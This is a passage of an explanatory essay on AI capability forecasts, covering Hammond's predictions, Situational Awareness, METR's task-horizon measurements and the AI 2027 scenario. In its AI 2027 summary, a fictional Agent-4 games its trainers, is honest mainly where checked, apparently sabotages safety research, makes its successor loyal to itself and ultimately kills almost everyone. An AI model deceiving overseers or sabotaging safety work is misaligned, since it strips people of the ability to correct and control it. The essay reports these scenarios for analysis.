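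Unlike Hammond's malware, the tools used in these attacks are launched by people. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July are closer to the AI "leak" he described, though they did not cause anything like the Morris worm. The NCSC also saw attackers exploiting only familiar weaknesses. AI agents search for these more thoroughly and cheaply, and can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency thought standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, but that may not last. In December it published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

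Organisations had about three months' warning of these attacks. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned of AI's effect on cyberattacks: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that by 3 November experts had seen AI uncover many more vulnerabilities but had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported that attacks had been increasing since September, over two months earlier.

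The episode also complicates Hammond's picture of slow governments and nimble companies. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Many of them could have fixed the weaknesses years ago. A public agency gave the warnings, and the organisations it warned were often slow to adapt.

**Proof of humanity.** Some websites had already begun to restrict access when Hammond gave his interview. He mentioned Reddit and Stack Overflow, which had realised that their data was valuable for training AI. He also expected discussion to move to private channels where users prove they are human without revealing who they are. The technology exists, and his essay names Worldcoin as an early example, but most online discussion still doesn't use it.

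**Nationalised computing.** Private companies are still paying for much of the expansion. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In the interview, Hammond used "nationalization" loosely, to include European data rules and treating chips as a matter of national security. Governments were doing both before 2024, so in that sense he would be describing the present more than predicting a rush.

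Hammond predicted only that science would start to accelerate, and this is his easiest claim to confirm because of progress in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) how Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. This problem in the theory of computation had been open since the late 1970s. Laboratory sciences may progress more slowly, because experiments and clinical trials take time even when AI supplies the ideas.

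### What Hammond has changed

Hammond's 2025 paper with Justin Bullock and Seb Krier has no dated phases. It builds on the "narrow corridor", an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while the state and society keep each other in check. Hammond used the idea in 2023, but expected AI to weaken liberal governments on balance. The 2025 paper gives equal weight to the opposite danger, a government that uses AI to watch everyone and punish every minor offence. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a similar concern in *Misalignment by design*, which discusses how AI could become the "operating system of the administrative state".

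Hammond's writing on the US road safety regulator shows the change most clearly. In his 2023 timeline, self-driving cars leave the agency with little to do by the mid-2030s. The 2025 paper describes how, in 2022, the agency had Tesla recall driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and police usually let it pass. Software makes every instance visible to the regulator, which gives the agency more control over driving than it had before.

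The paper is also more cautious about deployment. It describes a tax department whose AI system correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up. An AI system that learns by shadowing workers can't make up for a missing procedure. The paper also treats alignment as unsolved and includes loss of human control among the risks. Hammond had two co-authors, so these changes may not all be his own.

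Hammond described the same mechanism in a February 2026 interview for Forethought's podcast, *Can Liberal Democracy Survive AGI?* (2026), where he again discussed private alternatives to government and the danger that automated filings could overwhelm courts and regulators. He also held up Estonia, where people's software can deal directly with government systems, as a model.

### Would the state really stand still?

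The main objection to Hammond's "default" is that democratic governments respond when things go wrong. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend markets and democracy, arguing that the wider literature on permanent catastrophe underestimates the forces that let liberal societies outlast earlier predictions of crisis. Bullock and colleagues give the example of the early twentieth century, when industrialisation made mass protest easier and democracies responded by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining, which weakened the appeal of revolutionary movements.

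In Hammond's timeline, AI lobbyists and robo-callers flood congressional offices from about 2028, tax revenue falls a few years later, and the government still has not adapted by 2040. Each of those problems would give politicians a strong reason to act, and AI could help them do so. The Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* uses the same economics as Hammond to argue that easier coordination could repair public institutions.

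Hammond's best reply is that his forecast is mainly about the United States. He expects countries with high public trust and ministerial systems of government to reform their civil services, while the Senate filibuster, court challenges, procurement rules and public-sector unions hold back reform in the United States. The federal government's list of its AI projects, which it began in 2023, offers some support for this. It soon had over 1,000 entries, but Bullock and colleagues found that most were tools for handling data or supporting decisions. None were agents that could complete varied and complex work on their own.

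Hammond describes what happens without reform, so reform would not prove him wrong. Public records could test some of his predictions for 2032–2035, including a collapse in the share of tax returns audited by the Internal Revenue Service and a shift of civil disputes from courts to private arbitration. If AI advances as he expects and Congress passes no major reforms, but the audit rate and the share of disputes going to arbitration stay roughly the same, his mechanism is much weaker than he thinks.

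## Extending a measured trend: Situational Awareness and METR's task-length chart

Hammond took his date for human-level AI from a computer simulation, whereas Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, extended a trend line. In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024, he charted the growth of AI models and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He wrote that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

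### Counting orders of magnitude

The vertical axis of the chart in *Situational Awareness* shows effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training method. An algorithm that achieves the same performance with a tenth of the computing power raises effective compute tenfold on the same hardware.

Aschenbrenner measures growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. According to the abstract of his Stanford talk (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024), hardware and algorithms each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2. Together they multiply effective compute by about ten each year, or 10,000 over the four years from GPT-4's release in 2023 to 2027.

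Situational Awareness labels points along the curve, with GPT-2 (2019) as a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary schooler, GPT-4 as a smart high schooler, and an automated AI researcher in 2027 or 2028. It argues that one large increase in effective compute took AI from preschool to high school in four years, so another should produce a similar jump.

The hardware part of this is the best measured, because outsiders can estimate computing power from the chips and the training time even when companies don't publish it. Progress in algorithms is harder to measure, because researchers have to work out how much computing power an old method would have needed to match a new one. The labels "preschooler," "high-schooler" and "researcher" are Aschenbrenner's own judgment. He did not test GPT-2 against preschoolers, and no measurement shows that the distance from high-schooler to researcher is the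 same as the distance from preschooler to high-schooler. A model with 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4 could match a researcher's abilities, or it could remain at a high-schooler's level and make fewer mistakes.

He also left a third source of progress, "unhobbling", off the curve because it was hard to put in the same units. Unhobbling means letting a model use abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools or having it reason in writing before it answers. It turned out to matter a great deal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training. On an index of capability, however, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o 127. Lorica attributes much of this improvement to reinforcement learning, a second stage in which a model practises tasks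 and developers reward its successes. The two models would sit at nearly the same height on a chart of effective compute from the first stage.

Aschenbrenner's dates have held up well so far. He expected AI to outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and on difficult exams it has gone much further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a near-perfect score on FrontierMath's research-level problems, which nearly all graduates would be unable to solve. But graduate employees also have to decide what is worth doing, and AI compares less well with them at that. When METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked recent models to design new tests for its researchers, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

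Aschenbrenner's predicted date for an automated AI researcher is still a year or two away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which the company's Claude models lead its research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A simpler model by Thomas Kwa, listed among METR's *Notes* for February 2026, reaches 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Aschenbrenner's date is at the early end of this range but no longer looks like an outlier.

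Aschenbrenner expected AI's effects on society to arrive suddenly. He thought weaker models would take so much work to integrate that many companies would barely have started before a "drop-in remote worker" arrived that needed no integration. Hammond makes almost the same assumption when he describes an AI that learns a job by watching someone do it. Aschenbrenner also predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Private companies were still building the leading models in December 2026, but the predicted date has not passed.

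### How METR measures the length of a task

School ages are a poor unit for AI capability because they can't be counted. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed a better unit, the time a skilled person takes to complete a task. They built their chart in five steps.

1. **Collect tasks.** They used 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Converting data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster takes eight hours.
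2. **Time people doing them.** Professionals with about five years' experience made over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time instead.
3. **Give the same tasks to AI models.** Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a computer scored every attempt as a success or a failure.
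4. **Fit a curve for each model,** showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
5. **Plot the results.** The 50% task horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Each model's horizon goes on the chart at its release date, with a trend line through the points.

The curve in the fourth step has the formula

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as t grows. The function σ turns any number into a probability and zero into one half, so the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task exactly as long as its horizon.

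OpenAI's o3, for example, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Suppose it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 22 minutes, a fifth of that horizon. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the curve must then predict a 20% success rate on tasks that take just over nine hours, five times the horizon.

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days (about seven months) between then and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. That is an increase by a factor of 3.4 each year, with a range of 2.9 to 4.6.

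Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single point. If the hour-long tasks in the collection happened to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, which would raise the whole line but barely change its slope. The error range does not cover the possibility that progress speeds up or slows down, or that real work differs from the test tasks. They say these two possibilities account for most of their uncertainty about the future.

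METR extended the line to a horizon of 167 hours, one month of a person's working time, and got a central date of mid-2029. A line through only the models of 2024 and early 2025 was steeper and reached 167 hours in 2027, or even late 2026. METR had little confidence in that second line because it was based on only seven models.

### The newer measurements

The steeper line has turned out to be more accurate. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

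Some of that increase in speed came from changes to METR's task set. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. On the new set, GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer and that of one version of GPT-4 was 57% shorter. The early points moved down and the late ones moved up, so the line became steeper even though most of the models were the same.

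The bigger difficulty was that METR had very few tasks long enough to test the newest models. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, it needs many tasks longer than that. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR first published 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and lowered the figure in March after correcting a statistical mistake. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

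In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

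That is faster than Ajeya Cotra, a specialist who now works at METR, expected. In January, she guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Astra reached about 40 hours in September.

### From 12 hours to a working month

Anyone can repeat METR's extrapolation with a calculator. Going from 12 hours to 167, or one working month, means multiplying by about 13.9, or log₂(13.9) ≈ 3.8 doublings. That would take about 27 months if the task length doubles every seven months, and about 15 if it doubles every four. Counting from February 2026, AI would reach month-long tasks in spring 2028 at the slower rate or spring 2027 at the faster one.

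The table repeats this with both ends of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, and with Astra's working week of about 40 hours.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026, 12 hours | 3.8 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2027 |
| The same, if really 5.3 hours | 5.0 | Early 2029 | Autumn 2027 |
| The same, if really 66 hours | 1.3 | Late 2026 | Summer 2026 |
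| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, about 40 hours | 2.1 | Late 2027 | Spring 2027 |

At the slower rate, the error in one measurement moves the date by more than two years, about twice as much as the choice between the two doubling times does. The newer starting point narrows the range of dates. Task length rose from 12 hours to 40 in the seven months between the two models, which is 1.7 doublings, or one every four months. The two four-month rows with central estimates therefore agree on spring 2027, and METR's latest figure of 3.6 months per doubling gives nearly the same date. This agreement is weak evidence, because METR measured the two models with different tasks and "about a working week" is imprecise.

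The spring 2027 date is also for a success rate of only 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter, so reaching a month at 80% would take another 2 to 2.6 doublings. Even at the faster doubling rate, an employer who wants a month-long project to succeed four times out of five would have to wait until early 2028.

### "5000 times more capable"

METR's chart plots task length, measured in time, against calendar date. People often treat task length as a measure of overall capability. A paper from February 2026, for instance, projects that AI will be "5000 times more capable" than GPT-4 by 2030.

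METR's original doubling time of seven months gives the same number. A 5,000-fold increase takes 12.3 doublings, or 86 months, which runs from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2030. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in METR's revised measurements, and 5,000 times that is 292 hours. In the chart's units, then, the claim is that AI in 2030 will have an even chance of finishing a software task that takes a person about seven working weeks. That would matter a great deal to software companies, but few people would describe an engineer who can manage a seven-week project as thousands of times more capable than one who can fix a small bug.

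Other measures of the same models show very different growth. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, METR's horizon grew 61-fold, from 3.5 minutes to 214, while the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues only about doubled. The horizon also depends on whether models write out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures it without written reasoning and finds a horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5, with a doubling only once a year since 2019. At that rate, AI would become 128 times "more capable" in the seven years to 2030.

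Multiplying task length by the same factor can add different amounts of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Progress from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

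The leading models passed through this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, which probably made the doubling time look shorter than it was. But the easy stretch can't fully explain the fast growth, because the horizon kept growing afterward, from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the horizon would have doubled about every five months.

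### The critics and METR's replies

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople posting the chart on social media to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR itself claims much less for the chart. A two-hour task horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and does not mean that a model can work alone for that long. The AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person.

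A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can replace two hours of an employee's day, because the people METR timed were new to each task, like freelancers starting a job. In a small experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the code's maintainers. AI did about as well as the contractors' times would suggest, but worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. By this measure, a 12-hour horizon might correspond to between 40 minutes and two and a half hours of an experienced employee's work.

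Some critics think a 50% success rate is too low a bar. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a roughly constant chance of going wrong in each minute of a task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If so, an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Opus 4.6's 99% horizon would then be only ten minutes. METR replies that it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately, because this would take many more very short tasks and a single faulty one could spoil the result. It expects the trend at 99% to be similar, since the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at nearly the same rate.

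That reply addresses the trend's slope but not its level, which matters more to a hospital or a bank. The averages also hide a lot of variation between tasks. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks close to its horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A company that could tell in advance which tasks the model would reliably complete could rely on it much more than "50%" suggests.

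The most serious criticism is that METR's original tasks can be scored automatically, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this kind. In March 2026, METR examined AI-written code that had passed the automatic checks of SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, and found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models do worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with changing circumstances or limited resources. But performance on messier and cleaner tasks improved at similar rates, so they saw no sign of a plateau specific to messier tasks.

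METR has also studied other subjects and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. If the trends run in parallel, the chart also applies to other kinds of work, with a delay. For example, if AI's horizon in some part of accounting were a sixteenth as long as in software, accounting would be four doublings behind, or about 16 months at a four-month doubling time. The argument works less well for tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but said that much more work was needed.

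The last objection, Curry's from the two-curve diagram, is that exponential growth always ends. METR says it has tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity at a fixed date, and both fitted its original data much worse than an exponential. An S-curve looks just like an exponential in its early part, so METR can't tell from the data where one would level off. That is a good reason not to draw a ceiling on the chart, but it doesn't show that growth has no ceiling.

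Despite these problems, task length is the most useful unit anyone has put on such a chart. It can be used to compare GPT-2 with GPT-6 Astra, while most tests are too hard for the first or too easy for the second. The OECD uses task horizons in its scenarios for 2030, and the AI Futures Model, a forecasting tool, relies on them too.

### Is the line bending?

METR's chart shows that the time horizon has grown at a steady rate since 2024, faster than before, with no obvious further change in that rate in 2026. But two other METR findings from November suggest that progress has recently sped up again.

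The first concerns Anthropic. METR had unusual access to its internal data, including results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the main conclusion is that Anthropic's capabilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the speedup, and it found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

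Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

One of these comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who added it to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, after METR's assessment. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests, roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason in writing. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. He therefore suspects that Anthropic is going through the same one-off change a year later, and that AI's help with research has little to do with it. If he is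 right, Anthropic's scores should rise along a new straight line, as OpenAI's did, whereas if AI is speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper.

Some evidence supports the idea that reasoning explains much of the earlier acceleration. Epoch AI found faster progress on several measures from about the time reasoning models appeared, but no acceleration on an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of test.

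METR's second finding is about loss, the average error a model makes when predicting text. In November, OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, all measured on the same unseen sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, the error measure OpenAI used. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

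In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, gives the more mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training. According to its president, Greg Brockman, the model that ended this streak in March was the result of two years of research. If so, much of the drop comes from delayed progress arriving at once, and it will slow once OpenAI has caught up. This explanation fits the public facts well, and a steep trend over less than a year is weak evidence for a permanent change of pace.

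Falling loss does not translate directly into ability, either. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 showed that capability can rise a long way while loss stays about the same. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December and warned that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). In 2026 the reverse happened, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but the ECI and another capability index, the MCI, did not. Three METR researchers hypothesize that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

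The main counterexample is Google DeepMind, which reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, beat the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

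The two companies may both be describing their own situation correctly. Research can speed up less than coding does, because someone still has to choose the experiments, wait for the computers to run them and decide what the results mean. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, yet in a note for METR in July Kwa inferred only that coding tools made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Smaller gains can still add up. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The task was to make a training script run faster. AI helps most with work like this, which is easy to specify and score.

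DeepMind's position may also be changing. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said that using AI to help build newer AI systems was a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

METR's chart would be slow to show such a change because it plots public models by release date, while the companies do their research with stronger, unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that public models alone give little sign of a new acceleration at Anthropic, which becomes clear only when the internal models are added. A government that waited for the trend in public models to steepen would lose the months between a model's first use inside a company and its release.

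## AI 2027: a month-by-month scenario

Most of AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, takes place in the months between a model's first use inside a company and its release. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each AI system to help build the next, while the public sees only weaker versions. The lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, founded a research group called the AI Futures Project to produce the scenario and wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. His shorter 2021 scenario got many things wrong but correctly predicted American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

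The website tells the story under dated headings. As the reader scrolls, a panel beside the text tracks the AI's skill at tasks such as hacking and coding, OpenBrain's revenue, and the public's opinion of the company. The page also gives yearly totals for 2026: OpenBrain earns $35 billion, its data centres need six gigawatts, and AI uses 2.5% of American power capacity. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove.

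AI 2027 gives figures for power use and for an imaginary company's approval rating with the same apparent precision, although it could extrapolate only power use from existing trends.

### From unreliable agents to superintelligence

The table covers the story up to the point where it splits into two endings. "Research speed" is how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it would without AI.

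| Date | Leading AI system | Research speed | Effects outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agents that order food or add up a budget, unreliably | | Few people use them, but programmers' work begins to change |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a fast programmer that needs close management | 1.5 | People automate routine parts of their jobs |
| Late 2026 | Agent-1-mini, ten times cheaper | | Turmoil in the job market for junior programmers; 10,000 people protest in Washington |
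| January–February 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 | OpenBrain withholds it; China steals it |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 | Almost none, because few people know about it |
| July 2027 | Agent-3-mini, which anyone can use | 10 (in June) | Companies almost stop hiring new programmers; a tenth of Americans consider an AI a close friend |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any person at AI research | 50 | None until a whistleblower leaks a memo in October |

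When the effects arrive depends largely on who has access to the models. Theft comes early because spies can steal a model before it is released. Job losses depend on a release, and in May 2027 officials are reassured because OpenBrain does not plan to release its best systems. Public opinion turns sharply after the October leak, when 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

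The government learns about Agent-2 in February, but the President decides against taking over OpenBrain. By August his officials are drafting plans to seize rival companies' data centres for OpenBrain and to bomb Chinese ones. They join a committee that helps run OpenBrain only after the leak.

That committee has to decide what to do about Agent-4, which has learned to produce work that looks good to its trainers and to be honest mainly where they can check. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging safety research, but the evidence is circumstantial and China is only two months behind.

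In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs its successor to be loyal to Agent-4. By December 2027, AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. People lose their jobs in 2028, but AI systems in government handle the change so well that people are happy to be replaced. The United States and China fill special economic zones with robot factories, and in 2029 they sign a peace deal that is really a bargain between their AIs. The AI that results from the deal kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

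In AI 2027's **slowdown ending**, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts down Agent-4 and trains a less capable system, Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. The President uses emergency powers to transfer most of the computing power of five rival companies to OpenBrain. An aligned superintelligence, Safer-4, follows in April 2028. Both political parties promise a basic income to people who lose their jobs, and poverty disappears over the next few years, though a very small group of people controls the AI.

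The "slowdown" therefore delays superintelligence by about four months. The authors don't recommend either ending. In July 2026 they called for the major powers to agree to spread this development over "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

### Which parts had a model behind them

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, by asking what would happen next, until it reached an ending. That draft was then discarded and the process repeated. The scenario also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the roles of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

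For 2025 and 2026, they mainly extended straight lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027 they used two models.

The timelines model estimated when the leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. It used two methods. The first extrapolated METR's task horizons until they were long enough for such a coder. The second estimated when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, then added the time needed to close the gap between that test and work in a real laboratory.

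The takeoff model started from the superhuman coder and estimated how long each later milestone would take:

- **March 2027:** a superhuman coder.
- **August 2027:** a superhuman AI researcher, which extends this advantage to all the cognitive work in AI research.
- **November 2027:** a superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human one.
- **December 2027:** superintelligence in every cognitive field.

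For each step, AI 2027 estimates how long the work would take if only people worked on the software, then shortens the estimate to allow for help from AI. For example, if a step would take people four years and AI makes research ten times faster, the step takes about five months. The next step starts with better AI, so it goes even faster.

The model includes some limits on how much AI progress speeds up. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times faster because experiments need computing power and coding is just one part of research. In June, algorithms improve ten times faster, but overall progress is only about five times faster because roughly half of it normally comes from more computing power.

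AI 2027 says the progress it describes for 2027 might take a fifth as long or five times as long, so a year's progress could take ten weeks or five years. This estimate is in a box that readers have to open, whereas the months are in the headings.

AI 2027 has no such model for the job market, the polls, the theft or the President's decisions, which are based on judgement, with help from the exercises. A role-playing game can show that a president might hesitate, but not how likely this is. AI 2027 calls its account of the AIs' goals "best-guess speculation". Whether the scenario ends in extinction or universal basic income depends on one invented vote, and nobody has calculated its odds.

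### What the title claimed

Many people read the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying they didn't know when it would arrive. At publication, 2027 was their modal year, meaning the single most likely one, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to a footnote in AI 2027.

The modal and median years can easily differ by several years, because an invention might take decades but can't arrive before today. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 5% chance, 2027 18%, 2028 14%, 2029 10% and 2030 8%, and spreads the rest over later years. Her modal year is 2027, but she thinks it is 82% likely to be wrong. Her median year is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%.

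In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when they published. He also said that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people something to test and argue with.

AI 2027 may move too fast because it was written one period at a time. If three stages will each most likely take six months but could take years, a scenario that uses the most likely length for each will last 18 months. The real sequence will probably take longer, because at least one stage is likely to take more than six months.

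FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected much later dates. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives January 2032 as the company's median date for superhuman coders, based on the model. FutureSearch also made a forecast that included factors outside the model, with a median of November 2033, but did not publish it with the scenario. Even so, FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* gives a significant probability to superhuman coders arriving soon.

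FutureSearch also endorsed and used the RE-Bench method, so the disagreement came largely from the estimates each team used, especially for work that no test measures. Readers who see only the scenario's March 2027 date won't know that some of the forecasters expected to wait almost five years longer.

### titotal's criticism

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the timelines model after going through its equations and code. The critique mainly criticized the model's "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the task horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. METR's trend is exponential, so its doublings all take the same time.

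If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The answer stays below 10T for any n. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length. The next table applies this to reaching tasks that take a person one working year, or about 2,000 hours.

| Horizon at the start | Exponential, doubling every four months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
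|---|---|---|
| One hour | 44 months | 27 months |
| One minute | 67 months | 33 months |
| One second | 91 months | 36 months |

On the faster curve, an AI that starts with one-second tasks reaches year-long tasks only nine months after an AI that starts with hour-long tasks. The starting task length, which is the most carefully measured input, therefore hardly affects the answer. The answer depends instead on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. titotal objected that the team had little evidence for this assumption and that the curve fitted METR's past measurements poorly. titotal also found that a graph the team had publicised did not come from the model. The team has since replaced the graph and admitted in a note that it made a mistake in generating the original curve.

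Lifland accepted several of the corrections. He had already lengthened his forecast slightly in May in response to other feedback, according to notes in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, and in July 2025 the team moved the model's median a year and a half later. But he defended a curve with accelerating growth. An AI as capable as people at every task would have no limit on the length of task it could manage, so its horizon on METR's scale would be infinite. If such an AI arrives on a particular date, the doubling times must get shorter before then.

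This is a good argument that the curve bends upwards at some point. It doesn't show that the bend began by 2025, or that 10% is the right figure, and the predicted date of the superhuman coder depends on both.

In December 2025 the team replaced its two models with a single one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model. A significant part of the change came from the team now expecting AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding, rather than from the curve.

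The new model still used METR's time horizons, so the argument about the curve continued. In August 2026 the team itself listed this as a huge weakness. People disagree strongly about how much the trend should speed up, and their answers lead to vastly different dates.

### How the forecasts have moved

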